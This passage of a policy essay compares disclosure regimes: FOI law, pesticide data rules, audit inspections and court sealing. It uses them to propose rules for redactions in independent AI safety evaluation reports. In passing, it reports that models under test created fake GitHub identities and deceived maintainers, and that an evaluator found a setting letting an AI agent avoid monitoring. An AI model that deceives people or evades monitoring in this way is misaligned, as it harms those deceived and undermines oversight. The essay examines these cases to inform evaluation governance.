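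Exemption 4 is also limited to information that the agency obtained from someone else. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), the same appeals court held that the exemption did not protect the Federal Reserve's records of its own loans to banks. A score from the government's own tests arguably falls outside the exemption too, unless it reveals something the developer told the testers.

But another federal law lets agencies withhold some results of joint research with companies for up to five years, even results the agency produced, if the work falls under a cooperative research and development agreement. NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed one with the non-profit OpenMined. If the center's agreements with AI developers take the same form, it may be able to withhold its own test results too.

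### The UK's public interest test

British law protects commercial information less firmly. Section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts trade secrets and information whose disclosure would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests. A public body must still release this information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. Requesters can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

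Requesters sometimes win this kind of weighing. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal considered a request about whether and how the tax authority used large language models to check claims for research tax credits. The authority had refused to say whether it held the information. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the tribunal accepted that secrecy was discouraging honest claims and eroding taxpayers' trust, and found that this outweighed the speculative harm the authority feared. The tribunal ordered the authority only to say whether it held the information, and the authority could then cite a different exemption to withhold it.

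That case was about harm to tax collection, but section 43 requires the same weighing for commercial harm. The result often favours companies and departments. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), decided in December, the Commissioner let the department withhold information about ministers' meetings with Amazon, partly under section 43. The department was then in charge of the AI Security Institute, which has since moved to the Cabinet Office.

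A developer's documents might also be exempt under section 41, which protects information that someone gave a public body in confidence. Section 41 has no separate public interest test, although officials must consider whether a court would excuse the breach of confidence because disclosure was in the public interest. Like Exemption 4, it applies only to information received from someone else, so the institute's own scores should be easier to obtain than documents a developer gave it.

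The difference may matter less in practice. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), decided in June, upheld the Home Office's refusal to release an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The Home Office had relied on section 41 and on an exemption for policy that the government is still developing. If a department can withhold an evaluation of AI that it uses on the public, the institute has a fair chance of withholding an evaluation of a company's unreleased model.

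### What people have asked for

Neither country seems to have a published ruling on a request for a government institute's evaluation results. One early request to the UK institute was for information about a conference in San Francisco, including its budget and guest list. The department released part of this within a week, according to DSIT's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024).

American requesters have so far asked how the testing system works. The White House said on 1 August 2026 that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but would not disclose its contents or the companies taking part. Six days later, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the full text, the names of the companies and the government's legal authority for the scheme (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

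Protect Democracy also asked for an index describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. US agencies commonly have to produce one when a requester sues, under the 1973 decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*. In November, Byrne asked Anthropic for much the same explanation of its redactions, but no law required the company to provide it.

### What the institutes publish

The UK institute publishes more than the law requires, but chooses what to publish. In its policy, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests.

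Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the AI Safety Institute's first results, in May 2024, covered five models from major laboratories under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Readers could learn what such models could do, but not which one to avoid. The institute has since published results under the models' real names. In April 2026, for example, it reported that a preview of Claude Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts.

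The institute also combines results from many models. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the time testers needed to discover a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations. Every model tested still had some weakness. Figures such as these times are useful to the public and give an attacker almost no help.

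People outside a test may urgently need to know if a model misbehaves during it. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that models it was testing had created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and deceived people who maintain software there. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind and notify the affected users.

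Ministers say less about which models the institute has. In January 2026, an MP asked whether it had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on this because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer's decision to withhold a model could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

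The US centre publishes less about American models. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Yet most of the evaluations that NIST lists by name are of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the other two are joint tests with the UK institute. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so the centre doesn't need their developers' cooperation to test them.

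### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The closest Anthropic came to an explanation was a sentence in its launch post saying that the model was available only to some US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access quickly. It gave no other public reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

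A fuller explanation came from Washington three weeks later. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US officials had tested them. An American official said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so either the policy began later or the two companies did not follow it equally. Anthropic declined to comment.

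The US administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld the model because it feared what the institute might publish. But a public interest test can achieve little when companies supply models voluntarily, because the institute can't disclose results for a model it never received. Pesticide makers, by contrast, must supply their safety data. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded to the episode by saying that governments should make independent testing of AI models mandatory.

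### Open results and secret recipes

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on people, wildlife and the environment. In 1978, Congress amended the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act to give the public access to the objectives, methods, results and significance of any test on a registered pesticide, even if the company considers them trade secrets.

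The law protects manufacturing and quality control processes, the identity and quantity of inert ingredients (those not there to kill the pest), and the methods for measuring those ingredients. The EPA can still release these details if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice so that the company can go to court first.

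Congress dealt with competitors mainly by limiting how they could use the studies. For ten years, a rival generally cannot rely on the original company's data on a new active ingredient to register its own product, and it may have to pay to use the data after that. The EPA also may not knowingly give the studies to businesses that sell pesticides abroad, where the American restrictions on using the data would not apply. People who request a study must declare that they are not acting for such a business.

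The EPA is supposed to release the data supporting a pesticide's registration within 30 days of registering it. The public can therefore check the decision but usually cannot use the full studies to oppose it beforehand. An equivalent rule for AI would require publication of a model's safety test results at about the time of its release. The rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which were the main subject of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

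AI findings would often be easy to sort this way. The test scores that OpenAI shared with METR for the Sol evaluation are results, and a new training technique is a manufacturing process. METR's analysis of what limits Anthropic's research is harder to classify because it is evidence about a danger and also describes how the company makes its product.

An AI rule would also need exceptions that the pesticide rule does not. One would cover test tasks, because a developer could train its model on them once they were published, whereas publishing a toxicity test doesn't change how laboratory animals respond to it. Another would cover working methods of bypassing safeguards.

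### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its pesticide studies, sued to stop the EPA from disclosing them or using them to assess other companies' products. It argued that the EPA would be taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the owner's right to keep it from others, which disclosure destroys. But whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended mostly on whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it submitted each study.

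| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law provided at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that a company marked as trade secrets, if they qualified | Yes, for trade secrets |
| From 1 October 1978 | Public access to health and safety data | No |

Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto submitted its studies under an explicit government promise of secrecy. If the government broke that promise, it might owe Monsanto compensation, but Monsanto could only claim it afterwards and could not stop the disclosure. From October 1978, Monsanto knew that the public would be able to see any safety data it submitted. It could keep the data to itself, or submit them and gain the right to sell the pesticide. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the studies submitted before 1972,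 because she thought Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy then too.

Blackmun also distinguished trade secrets from reputation, much as the appeals courts did in the cigarette and baby carrier cases. If a study reveals harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, the government does not have to compensate the company for the lost sales.

The ruling gives legislators a good reason to set the terms of disclosure early. If California later decided to publish the confidential summaries it receives about internal AI use, developers could argue, as Monsanto did, that they relied on a promise. Their argument would be much weaker for summaries they submitted after the state announced the change.

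A disclosure rule announced in advance can still be unconstitutional. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as an uncompensated taking. According to the lead opinion, the companies had received no special benefit in return for their secrets, because they had already been free to sell cigarettes.

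The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It held that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit that the government can attach conditions to, whereas permission to sell raisins is not. Frontier models are probably closer to pesticides in danger, but none of the state AI laws requires a licence to release a model. A disclosure rule would therefore be safest from legal challenge if it were part of a licensing system or covered results without revealing how the developer built the model.

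### Twelve months to fix a criticism

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The Board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. It publishes the part of each inspection report that describes faults in particular audits, but does not name the clients.

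Criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors, initially stay private. If the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date, the Board cannot publish them. Otherwise they become public, although the firm can first ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission to review the Board's decision.

A firm can therefore keep a criticism secret only by addressing it, whereas a developer can keep a finding secret under an NDA even if it doesn't fix the problem.

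The Board explained in 2006 that a firm had to make substantial progress in good faith within the year, but did not have to fix every defect. The Board judged that the four largest firms had all met that standard in responding to the first round of criticisms. This is some evidence that the threat works, but the Board was judging its own system, and outsiders could not see what the firms had fixed.

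The Board's threat to publish is at least credible. In October 2011, it published criticisms of Deloitte from a May 2008 report, including a concern that the firm's culture might tolerate auditors who relied too heavily on what a client's managers told them. In 2013, it published some of its criticisms of PwC. Albert Nagy's *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) found that accounting firms lost a significant share of the market after the Board published such criticisms, so firms have a financial reason to avoid publication.

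It is harder to show that this pressure improves audits. Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) studied a different penalty, a public disciplinary order against Deloitte in 2007. They found that Deloitte lost business because of the order, but saw no clear change in its audit quality. Researchers also cannot compare the criticisms that firms addressed with those they did not, because the addressed ones remain secret.

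Between 2015 and 2017, some people at KPMG cheated on inspections by obtaining confidential information about which audits the Board planned to inspect and using it to check and revise their paperwork. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer under similar pressure might train its model to pass the evaluator's next test without fixing the underlying problem, so the evaluator would need to keep some tests secret.

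A year is also far too long for many AI findings. Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within a day, and it released several new models between METR's reviews in spring and autumn 2026. Computer security researchers often use shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. But no deadline would have helped with METR's finding that Anthropic's research had sped up, because there was no defect to fix.

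### Release to chosen recipients

In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), the legal scholar Christopher Morten argues that federal regulators have more power to release companies' secrets than they usually assume. An agency can disclose a document without making it public, by deciding who may see it, what they may use it for and how they must protect it. For example, a regulator could let independent scientists check a company's safety data under an agreement that forbids them to pass it to competitors or use it to develop a rival product.

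This fits the purpose of trade secret law fairly well, since a scientist who checks a result does not take the owner's customers. It would also partly address Cotra's concern that outside scientists cannot test the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. Anthropic's argument about helping other developers would apply less to a few specialists with no ties to those developers.

An agreement offers little protection, however, once a training technique has leaked to a rival in another country. The regulator would also need enough staff to choose the readers and enforce the terms, and it might prefer scientists who were unlikely to embarrass it. To limit that risk, it could publish its criteria for access and let the scientists publish their conclusions without its approval.

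Morten's proposal depends on a regulator that already has the information. The UK institute says it is not a regulator, and it relies on voluntary access. The EU's AI Office is better placed, although the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what it could share.

### Predictability, speed and repair

| Rule | Can a company predict what will become public? | How soon does it become public? | Does the rule encourage repair? |
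|---|---|---|---|
| US government records | Mostly: information it keeps private and shares on a promise of secrecy stays secret | Often never | No |
| UK government records | Less: officials weigh the public interest in each case | An answer is normally due in 20 working days, but appeals take much longer | Only if the company expects disclosure |
| Pesticide data | Yes, by type of information | About 30 days after registration | Yes, before the company submits the product |
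| Audit inspections | Yes, if it knows what will satisfy the Board | At least 12 months after the report, if at all | Yes, strongly |
| Morten's controlled release | Depends on the regulator's terms | As soon as the regulator agrees terms with the recipients | Only if recipients can publish or press for change |

The American records rule is predictable mainly because it so often favours secrecy. A company can promise investors that its secrets are safe with the government, but that certainty doesn't help a member of the public who wants to know about a danger. The British test can take account of the danger, but arguments over disclosure may last longer than the information is useful. For example, a ruling on whether to disclose test results about a model's hacking ability would be of little practical use once its developer had released two stronger models.

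The pesticide rule avoids most of these arguments because Congress weighed the competing interests once, in 1978. But someone still has to decide borderline cases, and a company has an incentive to describe an awkward result as a manufacturing detail. At least an EPA official makes that decision, subject to court review, whereas Anthropic made it under METR's terms in November.

The audit rule gives the strongest incentive to repair but the slowest disclosure. The delay can be much longer than Congress intended. Deloitte's clients waited more than three years to read criticisms that the firm was supposed to address within one year, and people who relied on its audits in the meantime had no warning. Such a delay may be tolerable for weak supervision at an accounting firm, where the public part of the report already describes the faulty audits. It would be much harder to justify if millions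 of people were already using an AI model with a serious unfixed weakness.

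## Applying the sealing test to evaluation findings

In November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report without justifying the cuts to anyone. A company that asked a careful judge to seal the same passages would have to justify each one. Four kinds of finding illustrate how much difference this would make, using reasoned guesses about what such a judge would decide.

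| Finding | Harm the developer could show | Public interest | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up a company's research | Small: rivals learn that AI helps, but not how | Very strong | Publish the estimate, its range and the company's doubts |
| The technical advance behind a jump in capability | Large: rivals could copy it | Strong, but mostly in whether people or AI made the advance | Withhold the technique and publish who made it |
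| The computation used to train a model | Moderate while the figure is recent | Moderate | Publish a range now and the exact figure later |
| A security weakness nobody has repaired | Large, and partly to outsiders | Strong, but readers can't repair it | Withhold the method of attack until the repair |

### An estimate of AI acceleration

Courts apply the presumption of public access most strongly to documents that help decide a case. In an evaluation, the closest equivalent is the evidence behind the evaluator's conclusion. An estimate of acceleration may be the conclusion itself, so the developer would need a very good reason to withhold it.

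Anthropic would struggle to find one, partly because it has already published similar figures. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its models' combined benchmark scores had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the two periods. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that AI had still not doubled the speed of its research, because researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It calculated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress.

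A rival could conclude from these figures that AI assistance is worth paying for, but would not learn how to get the same benefit. A government could learn how much time it has to write rules. A judge would probably order the company to publish the estimate with its range and any doubts. The judge would need to consider the supporting evidence separately, because an analysis of which tasks AI had sped up might help a competitor.

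### The advance behind a capability jump

In the same system card, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the faster improvement. The most direct was that it had traced the gains to advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. Anthropic called this evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive, and said it had told external reviewers more.

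A technique that makes models much better is close to a typical trade secret. A judge would very likely let Anthropic withhold it even though it matters to the conclusion. But trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding the interview details, because Anthropic could reveal how many people it interviewed, what it asked them and whether any disagreed, without describing the technique.

Judge Boyle made Philips publish a list of its trade secrets by name, because nobody could recreate a secret from its name. That reasoning works less well for AI research. If a well-staffed laboratory learned that a new kind of training data had produced a large gain, it would know what to investigate. A judge who understood this would probably let Anthropic hide even the name of such a secret.

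Anthropic named METR and Epoch AI as outside testers of the model, but did not report whether any reviewer who saw the details found its explanation convincing. Publishing the reviewers' verdict would have made their access much more useful to the public.

### A figure for training compute

Anthropic considers compute commercially sensitive. An exact figure for a new model could help a rival estimate what Anthropic spent and how efficiently it trains. But the public has good uses for the figure. It determines whether a model falls under the American state laws, which apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also helps explain why a model improved. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and readers could check that if they knew the growth rate.

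No figure has been published for the compute behind Mythos Preview, so outsiders have tried to infer it from Anthropic's total chip supply, which is a poor indicator of how much compute went into one model.

In the *Bartz* order, Judge Martínez-Olguín sometimes let Anthropic hide the digits of a number but not the unit, and refused to seal old computing costs. As a similar compromise, a developer could publish a range when it releases a model, and the exact figure once newer models have replaced it. A range from 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 would leave readers unsure whether the law applied, so the developer should also say whether the model is above the threshold.

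### A weakness nobody has repaired

Suppose an evaluator finds a setting that lets an AI agent avoid monitoring, as METR did at Anthropic, and the developer has not fixed it. The developer can describe precisely how publishing the finding would cause harm, because anyone with access who read it could use the setting that day. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave details of only about 1% of the software flaws the model had found, because nobody had yet patched the rest.

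A judge would probably let the developer withhold the method, but the developer would still have to justify hiding other facts, such as how serious the weakness is and when the evaluator reported it. Sometimes an attacker could find the gap just from knowing that it exists. More often, disclosing that the developer has left a serious monitoring weakness unrepaired for six weeks would give attackers little help and give customers a reason to complain.

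This kind of redaction needs a deadline so that the developer cannot keep the finding secret forever by never repairing the weakness.

### What transfers from the courts

Most of this reasoning would work outside a courtroom. Charnock and colleagues already recommend a similar burden for access. They say evaluators should get any additional information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that the developer should tell them the reason. The same rule could apply to publication. The developer could still protect its secrets, but it would have to explain why each passage it wanted to withhold contained one.

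Developers can explain each redaction, as Anthropic did in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. The person reviewing the reasons would not need to decide whether a passage is legally a trade secret, which can take a long dispute to settle. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, advises that a court can protect information if a party has credibly identified a trade secret and the court makes a finding about the specific information.

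Partial withholding works just as well for AI evaluations. For example, a developer that won't share its whole collection of training tasks could let a reviewer inspect a random sample. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research's view that such material is sensitive mainly when a company shares it in bulk.

### Showing a secret to someone who won't compete

Software developers often refuse to tell criminal defendants how forensic or sentencing programs work, because they consider the details trade secrets. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that trade secrets should not be privileged in criminal cases. A judge can order the developer to show the information to the defence under a protective order, which lets the defendant challenge the evidence while keeping the secret from competitors.

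This argument suits evaluations because it works even if the secret is valuable. According to the law blog Written Description (2017), Natalie Ram, another legal scholar, makes the bolder claim that developers of the same kind of software would innovate enough without trade secrecy. Her claim is harder to believe of frontier AI, where a few companies with similar resources compete to find better training methods.

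Courts have even let a competitor's engineers see secrets. In a lawsuit between the aircraft companies Wisk and Archer, Archer's lawyers wanted help from engineers who had left Wisk. IPWatchdog's *The Judicial Balancing Act* (2022) reports that the judge let them see only descriptions of secrets they had worked with at Wisk, for no more than 15 minutes, with a lawyer present and no notes. Showing secrets to a member of a parliamentary committee is much less risky than showing them to a rival's engineer. But 15 minutes would be too short to check an assessment that took METR eleven weeks, so a reviewer of AI evidence would need longer access under similarly strict conditions.

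Every additional reader creates some risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses. A developer can reduce this risk by letting readers work only on the developer's computers.

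A defendant also has leverage that the public lacks, because a judge may exclude the prosecution's evidence if the developer won't explain it. A comparable rule would bar AI companies from relying publicly on evidence unless an independent reviewer has seen it and can say whether it supports the claim. Under that rule, Anthropic could have used its researchers' advance as evidence about Mythos Preview only if a reviewer had been free to dispute the explanation.

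Limited access works badly when it replaces a public warning. Evidence in lawsuits showed that Yamaha knew one of its off-road vehicles was prone to flipping over, but protective orders kept that evidence from the public. Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* reports that one of these vehicles killed ten-year-old Ellie Sand in 2007, and that more than 60 people have died in similar accidents since. Nobody can know how many of them would have stayed off the vehicle if they had seen the evidence. A trusted reader of an AI evaluation needs the right to warn the public about a danger, even if the technical details stay secret.

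### Evaluations are not court records

The presumption of access exists mainly so that people can see how judges use public power. METR has no such power over Anthropic. An evaluator who reads internal documents under contract is arguably more like the newspapers in *Seattle Times*, which received private information through discovery and could not publish it.

This is a good reason to doubt that the public has a legal right to evaluation reports. Any presumption of public access would have to come from a contract or a statute. It is a weaker reason not to create such a presumption. A party that files a document to persuade a judge gives up some privacy, and a developer does something similar when it cites an outside evaluation to reassure customers and governments. The public also bears much of the risk if the developer is wrong.

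But the comparison with discovery does justify limiting the presumption to the evaluator's conclusions and the evidence they depend on, rather than everything the evaluator happened to see. METR already decides which redactions were important to its conclusions. That decision could determine what the presumption covers, much as judges in the Ninth Circuit require stronger reasons for sealing documents that bear on the merits.

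### When nobody opposes a redaction

Copying the courts' sealing test without changes would be risky, because parties seldom oppose sealing requests and judges usually grant them. The Fifth Circuit, as quoted by JD Supra, requires judges to weigh the interests themselves, line by line, because "most litigants have no incentive to protect the public's right of access".

An evaluator should be a better opponent of secrecy than most litigants, because it has read the passage a company wants to redact and readers are more likely to believe its conclusions if they can see the evidence. But METR contested few redactions in the Frontier Risk Report because it needed to stay on good terms with the companies. If only the evaluator can object, the test may therefore change very little.

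An advocate for the public could read the disputed passages in confidence and argue for publishing as much as possible. A flat fee would suit this advocate better than the reward for successful challenges that Engstrom and colleagues suggest for court records. The money should come from a source that the developer cannot cut off after losing a dispute.

### The risk of losing access

Companies could respond to stricter rules by showing evaluators less. Anthropic apparently had other reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, but the episode shows how easily voluntary access can stop. Charnock and colleagues also worry that developers may invite evaluators mainly when they expect favourable findings.

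Refusing evaluators altogether has become more awkward. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Charnock and colleagues report general support from the heads of xAI and Microsoft. A company that stopped all outside assessments would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

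However, a company can keep these promises and still demand the right to redact whatever it likes. While evaluations remain voluntary, the fear of losing access is a strong argument against forcing developers to publish valuable techniques, but a much weaker one against asking for written reasons or an expiry date. Those requirements place little burden on a company if its redactions are justified.

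### Harm to people on neither side

Publishing an evaluation can hurt people who have no connection to the evaluator or the developer. For example, an attacker might use a published method to break into a hospital's network. Anthropic's concern about speeding up other developers is also partly about outsiders, since a less careful company could endanger everyone.

Courts can already seal records to protect people outside a case. The Fifth Circuit, for example, accepts that parties sometimes have good reason to keep a confidential informant's name secret. But secrecy can also hurt people outside a case. Nine-year-old Gus Barber died on a hunting trip in Montana when a Remington Model 700 rifle misfired. Twelve years earlier, a rifle of the same model had misfired and shot 14-year-old Brent Aleksich in both legs. According to Stanford Law School, the Barbers did not know this because a federal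 court had sealed the record of the Aleksich case for years.

A developer that wants to withhold a passage to protect outsiders should have to explain who could use it to cause harm and how. The developer might say, for example, that the passage describes a training method another laboratory could adopt within weeks, which is specific enough for a specialist to check. Saying only that it "could accelerate other AI developers" is too broad.

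Nobody can take back a dangerous detail after publication, so a reviewer who is unsure should allow a short delay instead of ordering immediate release. The delay needs an end date, because a hidden danger can also cause irreversible harm.

### Delay and unpredictability

Weighing interests case by case takes time, and two reviewers may disagree. American pesticide law avoids much of this delay and inconsistency by dividing information into public and protected categories in advance. An evaluation agreement could do the same for easy cases, leaving only the hard ones for individual decisions. Conclusions and test scores would normally be public, and working attack methods would normally stay secret until the developer had fixed the problem.

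The reviewer could also ignore redactions that the evaluator considers unimportant. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions, which a specialist could probably review in a few days. METR's November assessment would have taken longer, but Anthropic had the full text for two weeks before publication, and a reviewer could have started when Anthropic received it.

Companies would still find some decisions hard to predict and might share less evidence as a result, which is a disadvantage compared with fixed categories. But the current terms are predictable only for the developer, which knows that decisions will go its way, while readers can't predict what they will be allowed to see.

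### Who should decide

The sealing test depends on a judge with no stake in the result, but a private evaluation has no such person. Four parties could take on the role.

| Decider | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | Has read the evidence and understands it; can decide quickly | Wants its own report to be convincing; needs the developer's cooperation for future work |
| An independent reviewer | Can have both technical knowledge and distance from the dispute | Has only the power that the contract gives; is one more person who could leak |
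| A regulator | Can compel a developer to comply, if the law allows it | May lack specialists or face political pressure; may have its own duties of secrecy |
| A court | Is independent, can enforce its decisions and is open to appeal | Is slow and lacks technical knowledge; often approves secrecy without explaining why |

The evaluator is in the best position to decide which redactions matter. It can also review redactions in a developer's own report, as METR did in 2025. But when METR is the author, it is a party to the dispute, and the developer could reasonably object to METR deciding what may be published about the developer.

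While evaluations remain voluntary, the best person to decide what to disclose is probably an independent reviewer whose decisions bind the developer and the evaluator by contract. If the developer ignored a decision, the evaluator could ask a court to enforce the contract, and the judge would not need to interpret measurements of AI training.

A regulator would be the better choice if the law required evaluations, because a developer could not then escape an unwelcome decision by refusing the next one. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this role, but its confidentiality duties make it better suited to reviewing secret evidence than to ordering that evidence published.

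### A modified test

A version of the sealing test that takes account of these objections would have seven rules:

1. The public can see the evaluator's conclusions, and the evidence important to them, unless the developer justifies a redaction.
2. For each redaction, the developer states in writing what kind of information it covers, what harm publication would probably cause, and who could cause it.
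3. Embarrassment, legal liability and lost sales from an unfavourable finding do not count as harm. Copying by competitors, security risks and danger to outsiders do.
4. The developer removes no more than necessary, and offers a range or a general description where that would prevent the harm. It may remove a conclusion only if publishing the conclusion would itself be dangerous.
5. If important evidence stays secret, at least one independent person reads it and tells the public whether it supports the conclusion.
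6. An independent reviewer decides disputes by a fixed deadline, after hearing from an advocate for publication, and publishes reasons that do not reveal the secret.
7. Every redaction has a date on which it expires or the reviewer looks at it again.

The last rule requires the developer to justify continued secrecy. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' organisation, points out that a party seeking a protective order must prove that specific documents still need protection, and that an old confidentiality label is not enough. With an expiry date, the developer would have to give current reasons for keeping a passage secret, even if nobody asked. The two-year limit on confidentiality in one of OpenAI's published excerpts works similarly, though it does not cover trade secrets.

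How long a finding should stay sealed depends on the information in it. A forecast of a future model's scores could become public when the developer releases that model. A description of a security weakness could become public once the repair has held, with a review after 90 days if the developer has not repaired it. A year seems reasonable for an exact compute figure. A training technique may stay valuable for longer, so the reviewer could reconsider it every year instead of releasing it automatically. Nobody has tried these periods on AI evaluations, and the first few reviews would probably show that some are wrong.

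Expiry dates also require someone to keep the unredacted text. A third party could hold a sealed copy from the day the report comes out, like the escrow that Charnock and colleagues mention for evaluators' notes.
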